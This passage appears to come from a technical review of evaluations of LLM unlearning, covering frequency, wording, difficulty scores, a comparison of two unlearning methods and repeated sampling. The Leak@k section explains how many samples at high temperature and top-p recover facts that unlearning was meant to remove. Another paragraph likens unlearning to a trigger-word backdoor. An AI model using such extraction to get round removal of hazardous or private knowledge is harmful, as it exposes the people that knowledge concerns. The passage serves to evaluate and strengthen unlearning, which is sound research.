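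The two tests also give the model different amounts of context. A question contains only the person's name, while a biography prompt contains the text up to the missing fact. The employer comes fifth, so its prompt can also include the birth date, birth city, university and major. The run did not target those facts, so they may still lead the model to the right employer. This could explain part of the gap between questions and biographies, but not the gap between the two groups, whose prompts contain the same kinds of facts.

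Question scores dropped partly because the model got worse at answering questions about anyone outside the retain set. For people in neither the forget set nor the retain set, the question score fell by about 25 percent and the biography score by only 10 percent. The retain-set score stayed above 99 percent throughout because the run kept training the model on those answers, so a developer who watched only that score would have missed this decline.

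Refusal training, which teaches the model to answer every forget-set question with "I don't know", showed the clearest gap between refusing and forgetting. Biography completion never fell below 98 percent for either group, so the run left the facts almost untouched. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that the model memorised the new reply, which had never appeared in its original training. A longer run would probably not help, because the loss approaches zero once the model reliably gives this reply. Ma and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect with preference optimization on TOFU.

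The Harry Potter run had the opposite mismatch, since it used continuous text and the model could still answer trivia questions. In both cases, the model best retained the knowledge in the form that the run had not trained on.

However, the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of frequency. The extra biographies used new sentence patterns, so the frequent group's facts appeared both more often and in more wordings, and either difference could have made them harder to unlearn. "Infrequent" is also relative, since the model trained on even those biographies in all 100 epochs.

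### A wider gap in larger models

With gradient ascent, larger models lost more of their answers to the target questions but kept more of the matching biographies. The trend was similar with SimNPO. Models of every size also kept more of the frequently seen facts than of the infrequent ones. Krishnan and colleagues conclude that as models grow, complete removal becomes harder and a test based only on questions becomes more misleading.

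The training settings weaken this conclusion. The two larger models used a learning rate of 0.00008 instead of 0.0002, which lowers the limit on each weight's movement from about 0.42 to 0.17. Their retain term also had a weight of 25 instead of 20. Both changes would tend to preserve knowledge that the forget set doesn't directly target, so they could produce the same trend even if model size had no effect. Comparing the 20-million-parameter model with the 50-million one, or the 124-million model with the 210-million one, avoids this problem because each pair shared its settings. But even the largest of the four has about a thirtieth as many parameters as Llama 2 7B.

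### Capitals, authors and general facts in OLMo

Krishnan and colleagues tested facts from ordinary pretraining using an instruction-tuned version of OLMo-7B, an open model whose pretraining data, Dolma, is public. They collected questions about capital cities, book authors and a mixture of subjects from Wikipedia. For each question, they counted how often its subject and answer appear within 200 tokens of each other in Dolma. "China" and "Beijing" do so 28 million times, and "Aruba" and "Oranjestad" 44,000 times.

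They split each set of questions into thirds by this count. Each run then removed up to 100 facts from the lowest or highest third and used the middle third as the retain set. The table gives the median counts.

| Questions | Infrequent | Middle | Frequent | Frequent ÷ infrequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 4,897 | 202,202 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
| General facts | 226 | 1,940 | 185,913 | 823 |
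| Book authors | 124 | 7,436 | 21,362 | 172 |

These counts reflect the model's training data more closely than page views do, but they depend on exact wording. Shakespeare's *Othello* is among the infrequent books because the question uses its full title, *The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice*, which appears near the author's name only 128 times, though the training data surely mentions the play far more often. The categories also aren't comparable across sets, since a typical infrequent capital has a higher count than a typical general fact in the middle part.

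The researchers tested the target facts in two ways. In the first, they asked the model reworded versions of the questions. In the second, they gave it ten example questions with answers marked true or false, followed by a target question with its correct answer, and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word.

When unlearning did similar damage to other abilities, scores on generated answers fell less for frequent facts than for infrequent ones. In the runs where the generated-answer scores for frequent facts fell as far, the true/false score stayed at 99 percent or more of its starting value. A model could therefore fail to name Beijing as the capital of China and still judge "Beijing is the capital of China" to be true.

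As described, the true/false test pairs every target question with its correct answer, so a model that always answers "True" gets a perfect score. Adding wrong answers, such as Shanghai as China's capital, would show whether the model can still tell right answers from wrong ones. One of the ten examples is also mislabelled, marking "No" as a false answer to whether sharks are mammals. But the score fell further for infrequent facts, which a general preference for "True" would not easily explain, so the test probably measures some knowledge.

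The evidence is also weaker for books. For capitals and general facts, Krishnan and colleagues report that infrequent facts disappeared faster on both tests with every method. For books, in their notes on the individual results, they report this only for generated answers under gradient ascent, only for the true/false test under refusal training, and for neither test under SimNPO. Books also had the smallest difference in counts, so the frequency explanation would predict a weaker effect.

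The OLMo runs do not show that frequent facts survive a long run. Their learning rates were between 0.000002 and 0.000005. If they also used 20 epochs and batches of 16, unlearning 100 facts would take about 125 steps and could move each weight by at most about 0.0006. That is similar to the limit in the TOFU runs, which used a quarter as many epochs. More training might have removed more of the frequent facts, but the researchers had little room to increase it because the model collapsed more often than it forgot selectively during their search for settings.

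Answers to ordinary questions got worse during the runs, especially when the prompt contained no examples. Even when question answering had declined considerably, scores on two general benchmarks, short versions of MMLU and HellaSwag, again did not fall. Both benchmarks compare the probabilities of given answers and do not require the model to write one.

The OLMo results agree with DUET's results for the pretrained Llama model but not with its results for Gemma. Nobody outside Google can count how often each fact appears in Gemma's training data.

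### The wording the model learned from

*Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* tests whether the text a model learned a fact from affects how selectively unlearning can later remove it. The researchers used TOFU and a second dataset of 862 facts about the lives and families of 100 invented people. They taught the same facts to several copies of a model, changing only the training text. Some copies were trained on one wording of each fact, some on three, and some on passages that combined many facts about one person.

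They then ran gradient ascent for up to 75 steps, mostly at a learning rate of 0.000003, and tested the model every five steps. The forget set described the target facts in wordings new to the model, and the tests used other new wordings. At each checkpoint, they divided the average probability of the target facts by its starting value and did the same for the retained facts. They plotted the retained facts' ratio against the target facts' ratio and used the area under the curve to summarise the run. An area of 1 would mean that the model lost the target facts without losing any retained facts, while 0.5 means that both declined at the same rate.

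The table shows this area for gradient ascent with one new wording of each target fact.

| How the model learned the facts | Llama 2 7B, families | Gemma 2 2B, families | Qwen3 4B, families | Llama 2 7B, TOFU | Qwen3 4B, TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording of every fact | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Three wordings of target facts only | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Three wordings of retained facts only | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
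| Three wordings of every fact | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Passages mixing target and retained facts | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Passages removed as a whole | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Mixed passages with one fact per sentence | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.58 | – | – |

Extra wordings of the target facts made selective removal harder in all five comparisons, though the difference was only 0.01 or 0.02 in three of them. Extra wordings of the retained facts made it easier in four of the five, probably because those facts became harder to damage. Three wordings meant three times as many training examples per epoch, so this experiment, like the biography one, cannot separate the effect of new wording from that of repetition.

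Mixed passages had a larger effect. When the model had learned a person's occupation, parents and children from the same paragraph, gradient ascent could hardly remove one fact without removing the others at the same rate. The researchers suggest that the model learns to attach all the facts in such a passage to the person's name, so training against one changes the others. Giving each fact its own sentence restored most of the selectivity, perhaps partly because single sentences also resemble the forget-set text more closely. The GPT-2 biographies also gave each fact its own sentence, so they may have been easier to unlearn selectively than ordinary web pages, which often combine facts.

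The area measures how much retained knowledge is lost for a given amount of forgetting, not how many steps a run needs. A difference of 0.06 is also hard to interpret on its own, so for Llama 2 and the family facts, the researchers measured the average probability of the retained facts when that of the target facts had fallen to 0.10. If the model had learned one wording of every fact, the retained facts were then at 0.16, down from about 0.47. The figure was 0.12 with three wordings of each target fact and 0.21 with three wordings of each retained fact, so even the best of these runs lost more than half of the knowledge it was supposed to keep.

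This second measure also casts doubt on the advice to train on several wordings of everything. Under gradient ascent, a model trained that way kept 0.15, slightly less than the 0.16 for one wording. When the forget set also had three wordings, it did slightly better, at 0.18 compared with 0.17.

### Sensitivity to small changes in the weights

*A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models* proposes a score called *memory removal difficulty*, or MRD, that applies to a single example. It comes from an analogy with mild brain injuries, which tend to spare long-term memories. If small random changes to the weights barely affect the probability of an answer, the answer should be hard to unlearn. The definition is

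$$\mathrm{MRD}(x) = \left|\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{\log p_t(\theta)-\log p_t(\theta+\delta)}{\log p_t(\theta)}\,\right|,$$

where p is the probability of the correct token at position t, n is the number of tokens and δ is random noise added to every weight. The noise in the main experiments had a standard deviation of 0.00001, and the researchers averaged over 200 draws. Despite its name, a low MRD means that an example is hard to remove.

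They tested the MRD score on ten examples from TOFU and ten from a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. They unlearned each example separately, with the same settings and stopping rule, and counted the updates it needed. Examples with a lower MRD needed more updates, and the order was similar under different unlearning methods. This is the most direct test of how much unlearning a fact needs, but it covers only ten examples per benchmark.

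On TOFU, the average MRD was 0.25 for examples classed as frequent and 0.64 for those classed as infrequent. A lower MRD indicates that an example is harder to remove, so this result agrees with the biography experiment. However, TOFU trains on every question equally often, so "frequent" here presumably refers to common kinds of wording or fact rather than repeated examples.

Length may also explain part of the difference. The formula sums over an answer's tokens without dividing by their number, so longer answers tend to have a higher MRD and look easier to remove. The simplest examples averaged 0.31 and the most complex 1.00. The published example of a simple answer, "Her mother was a nurse", has five words, and the complex one has 46.

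In the researchers' table, answers with a high starting probability have an average MRD score of 0.77, compared with 0.35 for answers with a low one. This contradicts their written claim that answers with a high starting probability have a low MRD and are therefore harder to unlearn.

The formula itself may be the reason. Suppose the noise changes only the logit of the correct token, with a small variance s². The token's contribution to the score is then approximately

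$$\frac{s^2}{2}\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{|\log p|}.$$

This is about 0.49s² for a probability of 0.99 and 0.13s² for 0.40. The confident answer's log-probability hardly changes in absolute terms, but it is so close to zero that dividing by it makes the change look large. "Beekeeper" would therefore look easier to remove at 0.99 than at 0.40, although gradient ascent takes much longer to remove it at 0.99.

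The researchers used the score to adjust how often each example appeared in training, so that the model unlearned the easy ones first. Their theory predicts an efficiency gain equal to the number of examples in the forget set, or 400-fold for the TOFU set they used. With the same number of updates, the measured gains were small, averaging 1.12 percent in forgetting and 2.72 percent in utility.

### The circuits behind an answer

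Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of a model produce an answer, which random noise doesn't show. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* looks at *circuits*, the connections between a model's components that contribute most to a prediction. They estimate a connection's contribution from how much the prediction would change without its signal.

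Their score compares the circuit for one example with two reference circuits. To find these, they ran gradient difference with a search for the examples that it removed most easily and those that it failed to remove. They repeated the search five times and kept the examples that appeared every time. The score is

$$\mathrm{CUD} = \frac{1-s_E}{(1-s_E)+(1-s_H)},$$

where s_E and s_H are the similarities to the easy and hard reference circuits. An example with similarities of 0.8 to the easy circuit and 0.4 to the hard one scores 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25, which puts it on the easy side.

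Cheng and colleagues describe this score as computable before unlearning, which is true for each new example, but finding the reference circuits first requires several unlearning runs on the same model.

To test the score, they replaced TOFU's usual forget set of 400 questions with sets that scored as easy or hard, and kept all other settings the same. The table shows their unlearning score, which is 100 minus the ROUGE score on the forget set, so higher numbers mean less recall.

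| Method | Easy set | Usual set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 50.4 | 43.4 | 33.2 |
| NPO | 57.9 | 54.0 | 35.7 |
| SimNPO | 67.3 | 65.5 | 47.9 |
| UNDIAL | 68.6 | 68.3 | 57.9 |
| Average | 61.1 | 57.8 | 43.7 |

The hard set scored 14.1 points lower than the usual one on average, and the easy set scored 3.3 points higher. Scores on retained data were also 2.4 points lower for the hard set, so a gentler run cannot explain its result. The choice of facts mattered about as much as some choices of method. With NPO, the easy and hard sets differed by 22.2 points, while the four methods differed by 24.9 points on the usual set.

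Part of the gap could still come from wording. The word "genre" appears 45 times in the hard examples used to compute the score and 28 times in the easy ones, and many answers about an author's genre follow a pattern that a model can partly reproduce without knowing the author. Comparing the model's score on each set with a retrained reference model's score on the same questions would show how much of the remaining recall is real.

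The easy circuits reused a few connections, mostly in the early and middle layers. The hard circuits used a wider range, with more connections in the later layers and some leading directly to the output. Cheng and colleagues argue that a run can break a compact circuit with a few changes but needs coordinated changes in many places to break a spread-out one. This is plausible, but they did not test it by cutting or retraining those connections. If they are right, a run that trains only a few early layers, as RMU often does, could miss much of the circuit behind a hard fact.

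Cheng and colleagues also compared their circuit score with a difficulty score based on MRD across the TOFU questions. The correlation was −0.27, so questions that one score rates as harder tend to be rated slightly easier by the other. They conclude that the two scores capture different information. But if both measured how much training a fact needs, they should agree at least roughly, so one or both must depend heavily on something else. MRD probably depends on length, while the circuit score showed almost no correlation with it (−0.02). They tested the circuit score on facts only in TOFU, where the model sees every question equally often, so their results don't show whether frequent facts in a model such as OLMo also depend on more widely spread circuits.

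## The Harry Potter recipe and gradient ascent on four models

Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter recipe trains a model towards replacement words, while gradient ascent lowers the probability of the original ones, so the two methods may leave different facts behind. Shah, Hu and Le compared them on four models and two subjects in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025, revised 2026). They report that well-connected facts survive more often than isolated ones after the Harry Potter recipe, but less often than isolated ones after gradient ascent.

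### Sixteen unlearned models

The four models are OPT-2.7B (an older model from Meta), Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 13B. The two subjects are the Harry Potter books and the US senators of 2000 to 2010. Unlearning each subject from each model with both methods gives sixteen unlearned models. The gradient ascent runs include a KL penalty, a retain term that keeps the model's predictions on retained text close to the original model's.

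Shah and colleagues list three epochs, a batch size of 1 and a learning rate of 0.0001 for both methods. For Harry Potter, they first strengthened a model's knowledge of the books, which took three to seven hours on four GPUs. Preparing the training data and then unlearning took another three to five hours.

For one of the sixteen models, Llama 2 7B on Harry Potter, Shah and colleagues downloaded the model that Eldan and Russinovich had released, which had been trained to unlearn the books in about 120 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001. Their own runs used a rate 100 times higher and probably many more steps. If they cut the 2.1 million tokens of the books into the same 512-token blocks, three epochs with a batch size of 1 would take about 12,300 steps. Each weight could then move by up to about 1.2, or 10,000 times as far as in Eldan and Russinovich's run. This limit wouldn't apply directly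 if they trained LoRA adapters, for which 0.0001 is a common learning rate. Even so, the downloaded model almost certainly had a much smaller training budget than the others.

Using the same settings for both methods doesn't make their results comparable. Only the recipe's loss has a lower bound, so three epochs of each method can produce very different amounts of forgetting.

### Factual, non-factual and hallucinated answers

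Shah and colleagues sort the answers into three categories. A *factual* answer gives correct information about the target subject. A *non-factual* answer is plausible but wrong, and a *hallucinated* one is invented, incoherent or about something else.

Eldan and Russinovich published some answers that illustrate the difference. One prompt describes an imposing building in Diagon Alley run by goblins. The original Llama 2 called it "Gringotts Wizarding Bank", which is factual. The unlearned model called it "the Academy of Magic", which fits the story but is wrong, so it would count as non-factual. When asked to continue a list of major characters, the unlearned model described Snape as a character from the television show "The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air", which would count as hallucinated.

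Three small OpenAI models graded the answers, and a fourth settled the 2 percent of cases in which they disagreed. Four people also labelled answers to help align the grading instructions. But the instructions define the categories differently from the paper's main text. Under them, the graders had to estimate what percentage of an answer was objectively verifiable, what percentage was subjective or unverifiable, and what percentage was fabricated or false. By that standard, "the Academy of Magic" is hallucinated because it is false.

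The graders also see only the model's answer, not the question or the correct answer. A true sentence about London could therefore count as factual even if the question was about Hogwarts, and answers of up to 300 tokens are long enough to include such sentences. The 300 direct Harry Potter prompts come from Eldan and Russinovich, whose finished model scored only 0.007 on familiarity. Shah and colleagues' graders classed 35 of the same model's 300 answers (11.7 percent) as factual. Familiarity and factual recall are different measures, but such a large gap suggests that the grading method strongly affects the results.

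### Recall by model and method

The table shows factual recall on the direct Harry Potter prompts after the Harry Potter recipe, and then how many percentage points recall fell under each method.

| Model | Harry Potter: recall after recipe | Harry Potter: fall, recipe | Harry Potter: fall, gradient ascent | Senators: fall, recipe | Senators: fall, gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 7.0% | 27 | 34 | 30 | 34 |
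| Llama 2 7B | 11.7% | 22 | 37 | 29 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 19 | 42 | 8 | 32 |
| Llama 2 13B | 23.7% | 18 | 41 | 5 | 27 |

The two largest models kept the most Harry Potter facts under the recipe. They differ by only five answers out of 300, which could easily be chance. Recall also fell by fewer points in the larger models, so their higher final scores don't come only from knowing more at the start. But the 7B Harry Potter result comes from the downloaded model, which had a much smaller budget, so this column doesn't isolate the effect of size.

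Gradient ascent lowered recall more than the recipe did in all eight comparisons. The relative difference was greatest for Llama 2 13B on the senators, where recall fell from 55.5 percent to 50.6 percent under the recipe and to 29.4 percent under gradient ascent. The model kept 91 percent of its original recall after the recipe and 53 percent after gradient ascent. These scores average the direct questions and three rewordings of each. On the direct questions alone, recall was 30.3 percent after the recipe and 19.7 percent after gradient ascent, so this model stated many facts when the questions were reworded that it did not state when asked directly.

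Shah and colleagues label the falls in the table as falls on direct questions, but the numbers don't fit that label. For Llama 2 7B on Harry Potter, a final recall of 11.7 percent and a fall of 22 points imply a starting recall of 33.7 percent. The 37-point fall under gradient ascent would then put recall below zero. For Llama 2 13B on the senators, the falls are close to the falls in average recall over all four wordings. If the other falls are also averages, readers can't use them to calculate each model's recall on direct questions before unlearning.

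Eldan and Russinovich warned that their recipe might work less well on non-fiction, which contains fewer unusual names and expressions to replace. The results for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 13B fit that warning, since the recipe lowered recall much less on the senators than on Harry Potter. In the two smaller models, however, it lowered recall slightly more on the senators. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because recall on the senators fell 29 points in Llama 2 7B but only 8 in Llama 3.1 8B, which is only slightly larger.

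The unlearned models kept 93 to 95 percent of their general ability. Shah and colleagues conclude from this that the models are "meaningfully unlearned rather than merely damaged". But they give one figure for each model and subject without separating the methods, so it is unclear whether gradient ascent, which produced larger falls, also reduced general ability more.

### The entanglement score

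To measure how well connected a fact is, Shah and colleagues built a network of names for each subject. The Harry Potter network links characters, places, objects and events that appear in the same chapters, and has 1,296 names and 35,922 links. The senators' network, built from Wikipedia articles, has 1,550 names and 53,835 links. They describe the senators' network as denser, but the difference is small. It contains 4.5 percent of all possible links, compared with 4.3 percent for Harry Potter.

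They then chose a set of central names in each network as anchors, such as the most prominent characters in the books. The *entanglement score* of a question x is

$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \sum_{n \in N_x} \mathrm{freq}(n)\times 0.85^{\,\mathrm{hops}(n)},$$

where N_x is the set of names in the question, freq is how often the question mentions a name, and hops is the number of links between that name and the nearest anchor. An anchor adds 1 each time it appears, a name one link away adds 0.85, and a name two links away adds about 0.72. If Draco Malfoy is one link from an anchor, "What house was Draco Malfoy in?" scores 0.85. Mentioning Harry Potter as well would raise the score to 1.85, although the fact in question is the same.

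The score therefore depends more on how a question is worded than on the fact it asks about. It is also close to a count of names. The average entry in the Harry Potter network has 55 links, so most names are probably within a step or two of an anchor and add similar amounts to the score. The popularity rankings in UNLamb and DUET, by contrast, don't depend on the question's wording.

Before unlearning, the models recalled high-scoring questions more often, with a correlation between score and recall of 0.39 to 0.51. After the Harry Potter recipe, the correlation fell to between 0.16 and 0.33. After gradient ascent, it was negative for every model on both subjects, between −0.14 and −0.25. These negative correlations are modest, since even the strongest accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in recall.

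The revised paper also contradicts the first version's claim that the correlation grew stronger after unlearning. The first version covered only the Harry Potter recipe and the books.

Shah and colleagues used the network measures to train a classifier that predicts, before unlearning, which questions the model will still answer factually afterward. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen question that the model still recalls above one it fails to recall, so guessing gives 0.5. The classifier reached up to 0.834 on new questions, but only 0.69 when trained on Harry Potter and tested on the senators, and 0.65 the other way round.

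### An overridden pathway or a damaged one

Shah and colleagues explain the reversal by what each method does inside the model. In their view, the Harry Potter recipe overrides the model's answers but leaves the routes to the fact intact. Well-connected facts have more routes, so the model still produces them more often. Gradient ascent damages the weights that store the facts. Because a well-connected fact shares weights with many others in the forget set, updates against those other facts damage it too. They argue that suppressing all answers equally would bring the correlation closer to zero but not below it.

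Shared weights alone can't explain why the two methods differ, though. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) analyses how unlearning damages predictions for other examples in very simple models. In linear regression, a gradient ascent step on an example with features x_f moves the weights along x_f. The prediction for another example x then changes in proportion to the overlap x·x_f, so predictions change most for the examples most similar to the deleted one. The paper proves a similar result for logistic regression when the deleted example gets a random new label, which is closer to the Harry Potter recipe. If language models behave the same way, training towards replacement words should also most damage the facts that share the most with others.

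A simpler explanation is that both methods weaken the original positive correlation, and gradient ascent takes it below zero because it removes more knowledge. One comparison, on the senators, counts against this. The recipe lowered recall by 30 points in OPT-2.7B and gradient ascent lowered it by 27 points in Llama 2 13B, yet the correlation was positive only after the recipe. But the models differ too much for this comparison to rule out an effect of the training budget.

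To test whether the score itself affects recall, Shah and colleagues had a language model rewrite 100 low-scoring and 100 high-scoring prompts on each subject. The rewrites added or removed names and were supposed to preserve the meaning. The table shows the share of factual answers before and after rewriting.

| Change to the prompt | Harry Potter recipe | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Names added to low-scoring prompts | 0.11 → 0.69 | 0.13 → 0.04 |
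| Names removed from high-scoring prompts | 0.74 → 0.12 | 0.37 → 0.62 |

The changes go in the directions that Shah and colleagues predicted, which they call their central evidence that unlearning acts on the underlying knowledge. But the rewrites also change how much information the model receives. One published example starts as "Ted Kennedy voted against the bill, citing concerns about cost," and the rewrite names the 2003 Medicare act and three other senators who supposedly joined him. A model that merely repeated the rewritten prompt would produce several checkable statements, including a false one, because Paul Wellstone, one of the three senators, died in 2002.

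Removing names takes hints away. In another example, a sentence about Hermione, Harry, Ron and Neville in the Room of Requirement becomes "Several students gathered in a hidden room before the final battle." Little in the new sentence points to Harry Potter, so even the original model might well continue it with a different story. Hints could therefore explain both changes under the recipe without any difference in how the model stores the facts.

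They can't account for the results under gradient ascent, where adding names lowered recall. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) suggests another mechanism, comparing unlearning to planting a backdoor, a hidden weakness that a particular word triggers. After unlearning, words from the forget set can disrupt the model's answers even to questions about retained knowledge. On this account, a question with more Harry Potter names contains more triggers, and removing the names lets the model answer normally.

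The rise from 0.37 to 0.62 fits this explanation better than it fits permanent damage, because asking with fewer names shouldn't bring back facts that gradient ascent had destroyed. But the model may not have recalled any target facts, since the graders could have counted true but general statements about students or senators. In that case too, the rise would not show that well-connected facts were damaged more.

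Another problem is that the starting values in the table conflict with the reported negative correlations. Before any rewriting, the models unlearned with gradient ascent gave factual answers to 37 percent of the high-scoring prompts and only 13 percent of the low-scoring ones, which is a positive relationship. The selection of prompts may explain the conflict. Shah and colleagues removed score differences between the four wordings before calculating the correlations, but chose prompts for rewriting from all four. If the wordings with more names also brought out more facts, the relationship could be positive across wordings and negative within each one.

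### What a matched comparison would need

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, show how to compare models at the same level of forgetting. They trained six models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and used all its biology articles as the forget set. They varied the share of training steps, from none to all, in which the biology articles could update only a small part of the network. The larger this share, the more clearly the model's internal activations separated biology from other subjects.

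They then unlearned biology with three methods, trying four to six settings for each and repeating every run with five random seeds. A run stopped early if its loss on biology rose slightly above that of a model trained without the biology articles. They compared the models once biology loss had risen by 0.4 from each model's starting value. With weighted gradient ascent and RMU, the most separated models had degraded about a quarter as much on retained text as the least separated one. With the third method, which pushes the weights away from their original values, the advantage was only about 1.3-fold, and the error ranges overlapped.

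The experiment supports the general idea that shared structure makes selective unlearning harder, although changing the models' training may also have altered their other properties. It doesn't test Shah and colleagues' reversal, because it measures damage to retained text rather than which target facts survive.

A matched version of their experiment would start both methods from the same copy of each model and include a new run of the Harry Potter recipe on Llama 2 7B. It would try several learning rates and random seeds, record the number of steps and save checkpoints throughout. It would then compare the methods at checkpoints where both had removed the same share of the model's starting recall on direct questions. It would separately measure damage to retained knowledge at those checkpoints, since methods that cause equal forgetting can do different amounts of damage.

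Researchers would also have to change the questions. Each question should contain the same number of names, the connection score should be assigned to the fact instead of the wording, and the graders should see the correct answer. Researchers should also test the original models on any rewritten questions, to measure how much the added names help without unlearning. With invented people, like those in TOFU or Krishnan and colleagues' biographies, researchers could choose how many facts are linked and train a reference model without the forget set.

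If well-connected facts still survived more under the recipe and less under gradient ascent when the two were compared at equal recall, the training budget could not be the cause. If longer runs of the recipe also made the correlation between connectedness and survival negative, the difference between the methods would reflect how far each run had progressed, not two kinds of forgetting.

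## Facts that appear only in repeated samples or other question formats

Most of the recall scores so far come from asking a model each question in one form and taking its most likely answer. Users ask in many forms, sometimes repeatedly, and chatbots normally choose their words partly at random. A fact missing from the test answer can therefore still reach a user.

### Greedy decoding and sampling

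Greedy decoding gives the same answer to a question every time. Sampling instead draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. The *temperature* setting divides the logits before the softmax, so a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged and a lower one favours the most likely tokens. The *top-p* setting limits the draw to the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so a value of 1 allows every token.

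Once "dentist" has overtaken "beekeeper", a greedy test gives the same result whether "beekeeper" has a probability of 0.40 or 0.0001. In the earlier simplified calculation for gradient ascent, going from 0.40 to 0.02 takes about 4 units of training, and reaching 0.0001 takes about 5 more. This extra training is short compared with the 92 units needed to go from 0.99 to 0.90, but a developer who stops as soon as the greedy answers look right will skip it. NPO can leave a fact at a few percent even in a longer run, because its push on the whole answer fades once the other words in the answer have become unlikely.

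If a fact has a 2 percent chance of appearing in each answer, the chance that it appears at least once in k answers is 1 − 0.98ᵏ. This is 64 percent for 50 answers and 92 percent for 128. The formula applies when every answer is sampled from the same prompt in a new conversation, because the answers are then independent and equally likely to contain the fact. If a user repeats the question within one conversation, the earlier answers become part of the model's input and change the probabilities.

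Sampling settings also affect whether a fact appears. A temperature of 0.2 raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the fifth power. If one token starts at 0.02 and another at 0.40, the first would then be drawn only about once in three million samples.

### Two hundred answers to each question

In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 answers from unlearned models for every forget-set question. Their leak@k measure is the expected score of the most revealing answer among k samples. When each answer is scored as correct or incorrect, this is the probability that at least one of the k answers is correct.

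Taking k samples and keeping the best would give an unbiased but noisy estimate. They instead use all n = 200 answers. If c of them are correct, the estimate for that question is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain at least one correct one. With 4 correct answers out of 200 and k at 50, it comes to 0.69. The true value for a 2 percent chance is 0.64, and the estimates would average out to that over many repetitions.

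Using the TOFU benchmark, researchers tried to remove facts about 20 fictional authors from Llama 3.2 1B. Because ROUGE gives credit for shared wording even when an answer is wrong, they used a classifier to check whether each answer implied the correct one.

The table shows the percentage of questions with at least one correct answer when sampling with temperature and top-p both set to 1. BLUR-NPO is a version of NPO that sets priorities between forgetting and retaining instead of adding the two losses. NPO+ENT combines NPO with training that concentrates the model's probability on fewer tokens. LoUK is the adapter method from *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*.

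| Model | Greedy | 1 sample | 8 samples | 32 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 34.3 | 28.8 | 63.5 | 79.1 | 88.6 |
| Retrained reference | 8.3 | 16.9 | 38.0 | 50.8 | 62.2 |
| Gradient difference | 29.5 | 26.1 | 57.0 | 72.5 | 83.5 |
| NPO | 19.0 | 20.6 | 47.6 | 62.9 | 74.5 |
| NPO+ENT | 25.2 | 24.6 | 51.4 | 65.5 | 76.4 |
| BLUR-NPO | 9.5 | 10.9 | 30.7 | 43.7 | 55.2 |
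| LoUK | – | 4.9 | 20.4 | 37.2 | 60.2 |

Greedy decoding and a single sample give similar average scores because large gains on some questions nearly cancel out large losses on others. Reisizadeh and colleagues split the questions by whether one model, whose figures match those of NPO, answered them correctly under greedy decoding. For the 81 percent that it answered incorrectly, 10.7 percent of the samples were correct. For the 19 percent that it answered correctly, only 62.4 percent of the samples were correct.

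The chance of a correct answer also varies widely between questions. For a quarter of the questions, the model gave no correct answer in 128 samples, so its chance of answering those correctly must be very low. If every question had NPO's average chance of 20.6 percent, the model would have answered nearly all of them correctly at least once.

Often a single token determines whether the fact appears. In an example from the MUSE news articles, the correct price of a driving test is £45.50. After the pound sign, the unlearned model gave "4" a probability of about 0.18. Once it had written "£4", the probability of "5" was 0.64, and that of the last digit was 0.86. These later probabilities could be high partly because many prices end in 50.

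Top-p affected the results on TOFU more than temperature did. With top-p at 0.2, extra samples revealed almost nothing even at a temperature of 1, because sampling is then limited to the most likely token whenever that token has a probability of at least 0.2. A company that serves a model can impose such settings, but anyone with the weights can choose their own.

### How many correct samples are guesses

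With enough attempts, a model can state a fact it never learned. A model that picked an author's genre at random from a list of 20 would have a 99.9 percent chance of naming the right one at least once in 128 samples. A high score at 128 samples is therefore weak evidence that a fact survived unlearning, unless a reference model retrained without that fact scores lower on the same questions.

Reisizadeh and colleagues included this reference on TOFU, and it reached 62.2 percent without any training on the forgotten authors. BLUR-NPO and LoUK ended below it, so their averages are not evidence of leftover knowledge. NPO and gradient difference ended above it, but they were already above it under greedy decoding. NPO's score was 41 percent of the way from the reference to the original model under greedy decoding and 47 percent at 128 samples. For gradient difference, the figures were 82 and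 81 percent. Repeated sampling made a user far more likely to see a correct answer but hardly changed where these two models fell between the reference and the original model.

Averages can still hide facts that only the unlearned model retains. One question asks for the full name of an author born in Tel Aviv in 1930, and the correct answer is Moshe Ben-David. At a temperature of 0.2 and a top-p of 0.2, both the reference model and the NPO model answered "Amos Golan". With top-p raised to 1, the most revealing of 128 samples from the NPO model gave the correct name, while the reference model still answered "Amos Golan". A full name is hard to guess, so this is much better evidence of residual recall than a correct genre. Comparing the two models question by question would show how common such cases are.

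On the MUSE news articles, scores after 128 samples were even higher, at 0.94 for NPO and 0.97 for the original model. These scores are ROUGE-L recall, which gives a rambling answer full credit if it contains the right words. The numerical comparison omits the reference model, but the published examples include some of its answers. Within 64 samples, it correctly answered that 669 would replace bus route 666. It also correctly stated that hackers had stolen 100 gigabytes of data, though both answers are easy to guess.

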